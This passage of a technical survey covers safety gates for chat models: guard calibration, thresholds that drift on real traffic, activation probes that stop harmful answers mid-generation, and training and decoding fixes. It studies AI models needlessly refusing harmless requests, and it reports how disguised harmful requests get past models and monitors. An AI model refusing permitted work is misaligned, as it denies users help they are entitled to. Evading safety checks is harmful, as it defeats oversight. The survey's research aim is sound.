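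Let $c_a$ be the loss from abstaining. The gate should answer when $p < c_a/c_m$, refuse when $p > 1 - c_a/c_f$, and abstain in between. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 20 for a miss and 0.5 for abstaining, the gate answers below 2.5% and refuses above 50%. For the hundred people with the ambiguous sentence, the total loss would be 50 from abstaining, compared with 95 from refusing them all and 100 from answering them all. With these losses for false alarms and misses, abstaining is never worthwhile once its own loss exceeds about 0.95, and the gate goes back to the single cut-off of 4.8%.

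Abstaining helps when the next check is more accurate than the gate on the same prompt or uses evidence that the gate lacked. A reviewer who gets only the same sentence will make mistakes too, and $c_a$ has to include the loss from those mistakes.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

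### Whether guard models' probabilities can be trusted

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the prompts it scores at 30% really are harmful. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there:

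$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

An early study, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), found that guard models are overconfident. It tested nine guards on 12 public datasets, and several made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Of the six that could classify prompts, WildGuard was the best calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4%. Its error ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. Single words seem to cause part of the miscalibration. The first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe, but gave a prompt consisting only of the word "unsafe" an 18.2% chance.

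When harm is rare, the cut-off falls near the top of the scale, so crowding there matters. Developers often train and test guards on sets in which about half the examples are harmful, so a score of 95% means a 95% chance of harm in a population like that. Elkan shows how to correct such a score when only the base rate changes. If the original set was balanced, the correction multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the new base rate. With one harmful prompt in 1,000, a score of 95% becomes a true probability of about 1.9%, and a gate with a 4.8% cut-off should answer. That cut-off corresponds to an original score of 98%. A guard that gives most of the prompts it flags a score of 99% is therefore little help in deciding which of them to refuse.

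In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested ten later open models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Six were general-purpose chat models asked to act as moderators, and four were dedicated guards. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both models used the default cut-off of 50%, so part of this difference may come from where that cut-off falls on each model's curve.

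All six chat models were overconfident, and Hu corrected them with temperature scaling. If $z$ is a model's raw score, expressed as log-odds, the corrected probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

where $T$ is a single number fitted on labelled examples. A value above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. With $T = 2$, for instance, a score of 98% becomes 88%. Hu's fitted values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0.

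This correction changed none of the models' decisions, because dividing a score by $T$ can't move its probability across 50%. It can change decisions when the cut-off is based on how bad each kind of error is. A raw score of −4 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, so a gate with a 4.8% cut-off would answer. With $T = 2$ the probability becomes 12%, and the gate would refuse. The correction doesn't change the order of the prompts, so it only moves the gate along the same ROC curve.

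Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful decisions, either. Before correction, OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest calibration error of the six chat models but the highest miss rate. Ranking items by its scores was also a poor way to find its mistakes, which limits how much it could gain from abstaining. When Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong.

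### A guard with a well-placed default threshold

Lek and colleagues built a guard, LLaDA-Guard, around the likelihood ratio. Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. A threshold on this score would be the Neyman–Pearson test if the estimates were exact, but they are approximations.

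LLaDA-Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out benchmarks was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version was slightly better at ranking, scoring 94.1 against LLaDA-Guard's 92.7 on a measure that averages over all thresholds. But at the fixed cut-off of 50%, LLaDA-Guard had the higher F1 score, 84.9 against 82.8. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, compared with 20% for Qwen3Guard and 23% for WildGuard.

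Qwen3Guard ranks prompts better but classifies them worse, so moving its cut-off might reduce its over-refusal on these tests. Lek and colleagues used a 50% cut-off for every guard because operators often don't know the base rate they would need to choose a better one. This is a fair test of guards as people install them, but it is less useful for judging how well each could perform after tuning.

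### Why reasoning can hurt at a strict threshold

Writing out reasoning before the verdict can improve a safety classifier at one threshold and make it worse at a stricter one. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and ran it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning improved its accuracy at the default threshold, where it wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. When the researchers allowed it to wrongly flag only 1% of safe texts, it caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

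Reasoning pushes a model's scores to the extremes, even when its verdict is wrong. Chegini and colleagues stopped a model after each word of its reasoning and recorded its verdict. In one example, the model's estimate that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. Once wrong verdicts have scores as extreme as right ones, raising the threshold can't separate them.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a more extreme case among guards that handle both text and images. A reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters gave 99.8% of cases a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall (detection rate). Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, scores cases without reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%, which a single fitted temperature reduced to 1.5%. Setting aside the half of cases with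 the least confident scores reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

Na tested only one reasoning guard, but the result agrees with what Chegini and colleagues found in several model families. The ROC curves of two classifiers can therefore cross, so that one is better for an operator who tolerates 10% false alarms and the other is better for one who tolerates 1%. Reasoning may still be useful if the system also keeps the finer scores. When Chegini and colleagues averaged a model's scores with and without reasoning, the average generally matched or beat the better of the two at a 1% false alarm rate. They showed this for detecting made-up claims in answers, not for detecting harmful prompts.

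### Why a threshold fails on different traffic

An operator who wants a 5% false alarm rate usually collects harmless prompts, scores them, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the scores lie above it. The threshold then depends on that collection. If real users write differently, their harmless prompts may score higher, and more than 5% of them could exceed it.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect by setting thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions, and applying them to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector compares the chat model's internal activity on a prompt with its activity on stored benign and malicious examples. Its false alarm rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded the 5% target.

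A small shift in the scores can cause this. In the normal model, a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms when harmless scores average 0. The rate rises to 13% if the average increases by half a standard deviation, and to 26% if it increases by a full one. Small samples also add some error, since only ten of 200 prompts lie above a 5% threshold. But Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance could explain a rate of at most about 9%, and when they set the threshold on equally small samples of real prompts, the false alarm rate was lower than with Dolly.

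The same failure appears with other methods. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a readout of a model's internal activity across 20 subject areas. The readout ranked cases almost as well in a new area as in the one it was fitted on. A threshold set for 5% false alarms carried over less reliably, giving a median of 7% in other areas but at least 26% in the worst one in twenty. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold for checking AI agents raised no alarms on 192 legitimate calibration cases. On 192 new legitimate cases with different wording and formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's.

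Detection rates change with the traffic as well. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) placed guards in front of chat models that answer medical questions. Small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful queries, with false alarm rates of 6.4% and 1.3%. OpenAI's moderation service had almost no false alarms but blocked only 46% of harmful queries. On Hu's broader mix, larger versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and changing the threshold can't help it detect a type of harm that its scores don't reflect.

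### What recalibration can repair

If only the base rate has changed, Elkan's correction is enough, because harmless and harmful prompts still get the same scores. The operator needs an estimate of the new base rate but doesn't need to retrain.

If harmless prompts now score higher, the operator can reset the threshold using recent traffic. This is fairly easy when harm is rare, because the sample hardly needs labels. With one harmful prompt in 1,000, a threshold that blocks the top 1% of all traffic must have a false alarm rate between about 0.9% and 1%. Checking the detection rate is much harder, because someone would have to find the harmful prompts, and a random sample of 100,000 prompts would contain only about 100 of them.

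A fitted temperature needs fresh data too. Liu and colleagues fitted one for each guard on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. Hu got much larger improvements by fitting the temperature on one half of a pool and testing it on the other. The two studies mostly used different models, but a likely reason for the gap is that Hu's test items resembled the ones used for fitting.

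Resetting the threshold restores the false alarm rate but reduces detection. When Tehabsim and colleagues used real users' prompts to reset the threshold of the detector described above, its false alarm rate returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The earlier detection rates had depended on refusing far more harmless users than the operator intended.

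The remaining misses occur because the scores of harmless and harmful prompts overlap. An ROC curve can't show whether they overlap because the classifier is weak or because the prompts contain too little information to tell them apart, since it measures one classifier's performance, not the best possible performance.

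## Finding out how much a prompt reveals

An upfront gate has no information about what the answer will contain or what the user will do with it. Separating these two unknowns helps show which errors a better classifier could fix and which need evidence beyond the prompt.

### The content of the answer and the purpose of the user

A prompt doesn't fully determine what the answer will contain. A request for a thriller scene set in a drug laboratory could lead to two pages of dialogue or to a usable recipe, and a check made before the answer is written can't establish with certainty which it will be.

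The answer can't reveal the user's purpose, because the model writes it from the prompt and some random choices between tokens, and neither depends on who typed the prompt. In the earlier example of a hundred people who send the same sentence, a growing answer shows only how much damage the five who mean harm could do with it, not which five they are.

Let $p$ be the chance, given the prompt, that answering leads to harm, and let $q$ be the same chance once the gate has also read the answer. The value of $q$ depends on which answer the model happens to write, and its average is $p$. By the law of total variance,

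$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(q) + \text{E}\big[q(1-q)\big]$$

The left side measures the uncertainty about harm before the answer exists. $\text{Var}(q)$ is the part that reading the answer removes, and the last term is the part that remains. The table shows three prompts that each have a 20% chance of harm.

| What the model might write | Chance of harm after reading the answer | Uncertainty that the answer removes |
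|---|---|---|
| One answer in five contains material that would do harm in anyone's hands | 100% or 0% | All of it |
| Half the answers contain detailed instructions, which two users in five would misuse, and half contain only generalities | 40% or 0% | A quarter |
| Every answer contains the same instructions, which one user in five would misuse | 20% | None |

A perfectly calibrated upfront gate gives all three prompts the same score, and with the 4.8% cut-off from the earlier example it refuses them all. A gate that checks the finished answer could release four in five answers when the harm depends only on the content, half in the mixed case, and none when the harm depends only on the user. These fractions limit what any later check can gain, however accurate it is.

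Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no prompt filter with much less computing power than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

### Internal states as the answer grows

Some of the most direct evidence that longer answers provide more information comes from chat models' internal activity. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, collected 22,000 harmless conversations and 11,000 harmful answers, cut each answer to 500 tokens, and recorded the model's activity every 25 tokens. Half of the harmless conversations came from real chatbot users and half from a safety dataset. The harmful answers came from a GPT model whose safety training the researchers had undone.

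Zhang and colleagues read the model's activity at the latest token of the answer. They also inserted the role marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a copy of the unfinished conversation, and read the activity at that marker. Safety training teaches a model to refuse right after this marker, so they argue that the activity there combines the model's evidence of harm from everything before it, including the answer so far.

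Right after the prompt, the activity for harmful and harmless cases overlapped. As the text grew longer, the two separated at the re-inserted marker but overlapped more at the latest token. A probe (here a logistic regression fitted to the activity at the marker) correctly classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples across several model families. Always guessing "harmless" would have been correct 67% of the time.

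The overlap at the start is less certain than the later separation. It appears in a two-dimensional plot of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and groups that overlap in two dimensions may still be separable in the thousands that the model uses. The 99.5% figure pools many points in the answer, so it doesn't measure how well a probe does with the prompt alone. The overlap also doesn't prove that the prompts lacked information, since a person or a good prompt classifier might have sorted them easily.

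The later accuracy also calls for caution, because the harmful and harmless texts came from different sources and the probe may partly have learned to recognise the GPT model's style. This is less of a concern in another test, where the chat models wrote the harmful answers themselves. Without the probe, Gemma-2-9B failed to refuse 76.5% of a set of disguised harmful requests. When the probe checked every 25 tokens, only 2.0% got past both the model and the probe.

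A more basic problem is that a long harmful answer already contains the harm. When harmful answers had reached 500 tokens, the probe flagged at least 99.7% of them on each of four test sets, but by then a user would have received several hundred words of forbidden text. Part of the rise in accuracy therefore comes from recognising harm that the model has already written, which is easier than predicting it. A designer would want to know the accuracy just before the first harmful sentence, and measurements at fixed distances from the start of the answer don't show that.

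The probe can still limit the damage. At 500 tokens, the unmodified Gemma model stopped itself in at most 1.3% of cases. A version of the method without a probe inserts the marker, lets the model write up to 20 more tokens, and ends the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. This version caught 79% to 94% of cases and needs no training or access to the model's internal activity.

The probe also needs little extra computation, because it reuses the computation that produced the answer. One check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer.

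### What the false-alarm figures count

The unmodified Gemma model refused 14.0% of XSTest's safe prompts. The probe raised a false alarm on 0.4% of them while the model was replying as usual. The first figure measures refusals and the second measures alarms, so comparing them doesn't show that the probe nearly eliminated over-refusal.

Adding the probe did not remove the model's own refusals, so the combined system would have refused between 14.0% and 14.4% of the prompts.

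The low figure shows that the probe rarely interrupts harmless text. On seven sets of ordinary exam, coding and factual questions, its alarm rate was between 0% and 1.8%. But when the model refused an XSTest prompt, the probe scored only an apology, because the model hadn't written an answer. Testing whether the probe could replace those refusals would require making the model answer every safe prompt and running the probe on the answers. The system would also have to stop harmful answers early enough, since the model would now start writing them.

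### The case that models misread the prompt

Another explanation is that the prompt often contains enough information to judge the request, but the model represents it badly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three models' activity at the last token of the prompt to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary instructions. The probes did this well, but they tended to classify 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench as malicious. The result was the same with 1,000 prompts of each kind.

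The training data for these probes included no harmless prompts on dangerous-sounding topics, so the probes may have learned to detect the topic instead of the harm. That would explain their mistakes even if the model's activity did distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Safety training leaves models with "refusal triggers", the harmless parts of the wording in harmful training examples. In the models' internal representations, the harmless queries they refuse are closer to these triggers than the ones they accept.

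*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, harmful prompts and over-refused harmless ones formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. This suggests that the model extracted the information it needed to tell them apart, then failed to use it. The evidence again comes from two-dimensional plots, but it fits An and colleagues' finding that models sometimes refuse prompts they can correctly judge to be harmless. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal users, also describes recognising harm and refusing as apparently separable processes.

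One correction may not fix over-refusal for every kind of request. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) cites partial support for the view that no single direction in a model's internal activity captures over-refusal across different tasks.

### How training spreads refusals to harmless prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain how the misreading could arise during safety training. Suppose training teaches the model to refuse a toxic prompt $x$. The chance that it refuses some other prompt $x'$ then changes roughly in proportion to how similar the two are:

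$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

$K$ compares two prompts' gradients, the directions in which training on each prompt would move the model's parameters. If the gradients point the same way, training on one prompt has a similar effect on the model's response to the other. Lu and colleagues measured $K$ on 25 prompts of each kind and found that it stayed high between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes throughout safety training.

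The proposed remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training that uses 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest and 500 toxic prompts. This stage adjusts the model only up to a middle layer, so that prompts from the same group produce similar activity in that layer and prompts from different groups produce dissimilar activity. The hardest pairs have the most influence on the adjustments. Ordinary safety training follows, and it causes fewer refusals of the look-alikes than it would without the added stage.

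Contrastive refinement cut Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 66% to 29% on the hard subset of OR-Bench, which was not used in training. A guard model classified 94% of its responses to harmful prompts as safe, down from 95%. Adding the same look-alikes to ordinary safety training reduced refusals only to 47%. However, a judge model chose the contrastively refined model's answers over the conventionally trained model's only 45.8% of the time.

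Contrastive refinement did less well when Chen and colleagues retested it on three older chat models against plain fine-tuning on examples of correct answers and refusals. It produced fewer needless refusals than plain fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons, although those 7 included the hard subset of OR-Bench for all three models. It scored lower in all six safety comparisons.

Chen and colleagues' own account concerns the balance between two possible lessons. For a harmless look-alike $x$, they define the model's preference for refusing as

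$$m = \log P(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log P(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

Gradients from harmful examples are similar, so they add up along a few shared directions. For harmless look-alikes, those directions are closer to the gradient that would teach a refusal than to the one that would teach a helpful answer. Training on harmful examples can therefore raise $m$ even when the training data pair every look-alike with a helpful answer.

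Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions and stores them as the columns of a matrix $V$. It then removes these directions from the gradient $g$ of each harmless look-alike:

$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^{\top}g$$

The gradients from harmful examples stay as they are, so the model still learns to refuse. A contrastive term like the one in Lu and colleagues' method also pushes the two groups apart.

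The released Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 26.5% of the held-out hard prompts from OR-Bench. Plain fine-tuning on 500 examples raised this to 66.0%, and GOAL raised it to 77.0% with the same examples. So most of the improvement came from showing the model correct decisions, and GOAL's more elaborate method added 11 points.

The work by Zhang, Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing the two accounts side by side. To address the misreading, their method gives less weight in safety training to malicious examples that produce internal activity similar to that of over-refused prompts. It also trains the model to refuse after a few words of an answer, on the theory that the prompt alone doesn't give the model enough information to decide.

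With neither change, the safety-trained Llama-3-8B refused 74.7% of the hard prompts from OR-Bench. Reweighting alone reduced this to 54.6%, delaying refusals alone to 67.8%, and both together to 41.7%. In this model, using reweighting to correct the treatment of look-alikes helped about three times as much as delaying refusals, and the combined reduction was larger than the sum of the two separate reductions.

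On Mistral-7B, the two changes together reduced refusals from 50.0% to 27.9%. But the model's rate of harmful answers on one safety benchmark doubled from 11.3% to 22.7%, so some of the drop in refusals came from the model being more willing to answer overall.

### Rewordings that flip the decision

Rewording a request is a more direct test. If two wordings express the same intent and the model answers one but refuses the other, missing information can't explain the difference, and at least one of the decisions is wrong. For example, OpenAI gave o3 two versions of a question about fireworks. The test fails only if people with bad intentions tend to prefer one wording, because the wording would then be evidence about the user.

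Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, applied this idea on a large scale. They took 2,000 prompts from over-refusal benchmarks and generated five rewordings of each. They used automatic checks to keep only those that were close in meaning, different in wording and of moderate apparent risk. They then sent about 10,000 prompts to each of nine models. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of them, o3 refused 8.2% and Qwen2.5-7B refused 1.9%.

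The study also measures how contradictory the refusals are. For each refused prompt, it finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It scores how differently the model processes the refused prompt and those five, using the meanings of the tokens, their probabilities and how predictable the text is overall. A refusal counts as severely confused if its average score is at least 0.75.

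Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By this measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. An operator who looked only at refusal rates would have judged the two models equally good.

The 40.9% doesn't measure the share of Mistral's refusals that better training could fix. The accepted neighbours came from the whole collection, so many may be different requests rather than rewordings of the refused one. The similarity check required a score of only 0.60, where 1 means identical, so it could have let through rewordings that changed the intent. The models' average confusion scores all lay between 0.67 and 0.754, so a cut-off at 0.75 exaggerates small differences between them.

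Comparing prompts within one model is more informative. Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of the risky-looking rewordings and 4.2% of the low-risk ones that stayed close to the original. But 27.8% of its refusals of risky-looking prompts were severely confused, compared with 59.4% of its refusals of low-risk ones. This suggests that its refusals are least defensible on the mildest wordings, where a careful reader would have the least trouble. Both severe-confusion rates are based on fewer than 40 refusals, so the exact gap between them is uncertain.

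### Estimating the fixable share

Retraining experiments give a rough estimate of how many needless refusals a model could avoid using the prompt alone. As in Kim and Kim's experiment, if retraining removes refusals without letting more harm through, missing information can't have caused them. The table applies this reasoning to the hard subset of OR-Bench. "Before" refers to the model with conventional safety training in Lu and colleagues' study, and to the released chat model in the other two.

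| Study and model | Harmless prompts refused, before and after | Harmful requests handled safely, before and after | Share of refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% | 56% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 93% → 91% | 63% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 74% → 23% | 99.8% → 98.6% | 69% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 65% → 39% | 86% → 91% | 40% |

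Each study used its own safety test, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. In three of the four, safety fell by one or two points, so a little of the gain may come from the model becoming more permissive. The last row shows the clearest improvement, because both kinds of error fell. But the same method barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's average over-refusal rate across three benchmarks, which went from 15.1% to 14.8%.

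The shares show that many benchmark errors are fixable, but the proportion is probably lower in real traffic. OR-Bench consists mostly of prompts that other models could judge safe from the wording, so nearly all of them should be decidable from the prompt. Real users also send dual-use requests, where the wording may not be enough to decide whether they are safe.

An operator can estimate the split for its own traffic with a small review. It could collect 200 refused requests that it knows were harmless because it has verified the customers' identity and work, and mix them with known harmful ones. Reviewers would judge each request first from the prompt alone, then after reading a full answer that the operator generates privately, and finally after learning who sent it. They must catch the same share of harmful requests at each stage, because otherwise they could clear every harmless one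 by approving everything.

If reviewers judge 110 of the 200 cases harmless from the prompt alone and another 50 harmless after reading the answer, then a better prompt classifier could fix about 55% of the errors, and checking the answer could fix a further 25%. Fixing the remaining 20% depends on evidence about the user. Several people should judge each case, because reviewers often disagree about what is harmless.

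Rewording the refused requests is a cheaper check on the same sample. The operator writes several versions of each request, has a person confirm that the intent is unchanged, and counts how many requests the gate accepts in at least one version. This count will usually underestimate the gate's errors, because the gate can wrongly refuse every version of a harmless request. But if the count is already large, the operator should improve the prompt classifier before paying for checks on the answer.

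## Training a model not to settle the matter in its first words

Even without an outside filter, a chat model can make a one-shot decision, because safety training mostly changes how it begins an answer. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment in 2024. They found that a safety-trained model's predictions differ from the base model's mainly over the first few tokens, and that later tokens tend to follow from the first few. If the model begins its answer to a harmless prompt with a refusal, the rest will probably be a refusal too.

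### Why learning concentrates at the start

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training has this effect. Autoregressive consistency is their term for a model's tendency to continue in whatever direction its answer has already taken. In the strict form that they use for their proof, a base model has this property if, after some early position in the answer,

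$$P_{\text{base}}(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) > 1 - \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<n}$ is the answer so far, $y_n$ is the next token and $\epsilon$ is small. In other words, after the first few words the model can predict the rest almost with certainty.

Supervised fine-tuning on an example refusal $r$ minimises

$$L = -\sum_n \log P(r_n \mid x, r_{<n})$$

Each token of the example contributes one term, which pushes up the raw score of the correct token by an amount proportional to $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives "Sorry" a 5% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request, the push is proportional to 0.95. After "Sorry, but I can't help", the model may give "with" a 99% chance, so the push is proportional to only 0.01.

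Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this. At the later positions, a small change in the model's parameters can shift its predictions at a rate of at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the raw scores. The first training step therefore changes the opening and leaves later predictions almost as they were. Because those predictions are still confident, the same thing happens at each later step. Training teaches the model to start a refusal, and the model completes it with abilities the base model already had.

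The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning. It also assumes probabilities close to 1, which are rare in real text. On 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, two Llama base models assigned much higher probabilities after the first few tokens, but Lyu and colleagues describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At 0.5 the push from training is still substantial, so the model should still learn from later tokens, though less than from early ones.

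Experiments that change only the opening support this account. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built AlignBeam, which blends a small safety-trained model's token probabilities into another model's for the first few tokens. It tries several openings, and a judge model picks the safest result. By itself, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.5% of one set of harmful requests. It refused 92.7% with three blended tokens and 97.3% with twenty. Its refusals of harmless prompts, measured on the hard subset of OR-Bench, rose from 11.0% to 22.7% with three tokens and 32.4% with twenty. Going from three tokens to twenty therefore raised refusals of harmful requests by about five percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by about ten.

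A response's opening doesn't always determine the rest. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model after fine-tuning it on harmful examples. For 32 harmful requests, the model's probability of opening with a refusal was above 90%, yet it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them. Their defence trains the model on whole refusals as well as on the first token. Training on both worked better than training on either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the defended models refused an average of only 2.7% of XSTest's safe prompts.

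### What a refusal opening does to harmless prompts

Chawla and colleagues also forced the base Llama-3.1-8B to begin every answer with a statement that it could not comply. Its refusal rate rose from 10% to 29% on 100 harmless requests, and from 11.0% to 23.7% on the hard subset of OR-Bench. So a wrong opening can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered, even without safety training.

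On harmful requests, the same opening raised refusals from 17.5% to 97.7%. The forced words were identical, so the gap between 29% on harmless requests and 97.7% on harmful ones must come from the prompts. The model still used the prompt after the opening and often went on to help when the request was harmless. These rates come from matching stock phrases, including "I cannot", so they make sense only if the count excludes the forced words.

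Forcing a model's opening words shows what happens after it has begun to refuse. Kim and Kim examined how training makes it begin that way. As described earlier, they fine-tuned base models on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, whose form they varied, and 1,024 ordinary instructions with normal answers. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B behaved after training on each of eight forms of refusal. The last column covers two sets of harmful requests.

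| Form of the example refusals | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock apology, then reasons | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% and 4% |
| Stock apology only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| One of 15 varied apologies, then reasons | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Apology in the middle of the reasons | 58% | 3% and 3% |
| Apology after the reasons | 60% | 2% and 4% |
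| Reasons only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% and 5% |

The second row is surprising because "Thank you for asking!" isn't a refusal. But the phrase appeared only after harmful requests in the training data, so it probably worked as a label. A model can learn when to produce a fixed label from a few alarming words in the prompt. It has to use more of the request to open with a reason, such as why counterfeiting money is illegal.

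To look for this difference, Kim and Kim checked by hand which words in the prompt had most influenced the model. After training on reasons only, the influential words were meaningful parts of the request in 78 of 79 XSTest prompts. After training with the stock apology, they were meaningful parts of the request in only 7 prompts, risky-sounding words in 48, and words with little meaning in 24.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the apology only to training examples that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% after training on reasons only. For "steal", the figure fell from 64% to 52%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the apology went with any of the other four words. With 50 test questions per word, the difference between 36% and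 42% is only three refusals.

### What it costs to leave out the apology

Training on reasons only takes little work, because a developer can edit existing examples instead of collecting new ones. Leaving out the apology also works without training. When Kim and Kim put two example refusals in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered 52% of the safe XSTest prompts when the examples included the apology and 81% when they gave only reasons. The same change raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 6% on one set and from 3% to 6% on the other.

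The fine-tuned version also gives up little safety. On four harder safety benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B complied with an average of 20% of requests after training on reasons only and 21% after training with the apology. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell from 54.1 to 53.3, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell more, from 52.3 to 46.5. Mistral-7B's MMLU score rose by about four points, so the drop may not be a general effect.

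The trained model still decides in its opening words, based only on the prompt. Removing the apology makes that decision more accurate but does not delay it.

### Correcting the first ten tokens

A developer can also adjust a model's token probabilities as it writes, without changing its parameters. *Please refuse to answer me!* does this with contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of predictions and uses the difference to choose the next token. Its test case is the question "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which Qwen3-8B refused. The model gave a 60.8% probability to "I", the first word of "I'm sorry", compared with 0.9% for "Kill" and 0.4% for "Sure", so openings that led to an answer were possible but unlikely.

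The method runs the model twice at each of the first ten positions, once with the user's prompt alone and once with an added instruction to refuse. With $f$ for the raw scores, $\sigma$ for the softmax function and $p^*$ for the instruction, it calculates

$$\Delta P_n = \sigma\big(f(y_n \mid p^*, x, y_{<n}) - f(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$$

This gives a high value to tokens that the instruction made more likely. The method then chooses the next token using

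$$P(y_n \mid p^*, x, y_{<n}) \pm \alpha\,\Delta P_n$$

with $\alpha = 4.5$. It adds the second term if both runs favour the same token and the run without the instruction is at least 90% as confident as the other. Otherwise it subtracts the term. The idea is that a model refuses a plainly harmful request whether or not it has an instruction to do so, whereas on a harmless request the instruction changes its preferred opening. In the Call of Duty example, subtraction raised "Kill" to about 90%, and the model went on to explain the game.

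Across three sets of harmless prompts, the average refusal rate fell from 32.6% to 16.6% for Llama-3-8B, from 41.2% to 33.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 14.8% to 7.9% for Qwen3-8B. All three models still refused more than 99% of malicious requests on average. Always subtracting the term cut needless refusals further, but it also lowered the average refusal rate for malicious requests to 97.5%. Generation took about 3% longer, because the method needs the second run for just ten tokens.

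Most of the benefit came from correcting just the first five tokens, which left Llama-3-8B's needless refusals at 16.5%, compared with 16.3% for correcting the whole answer. This is further evidence that the opening tokens determine whether the model refuses.

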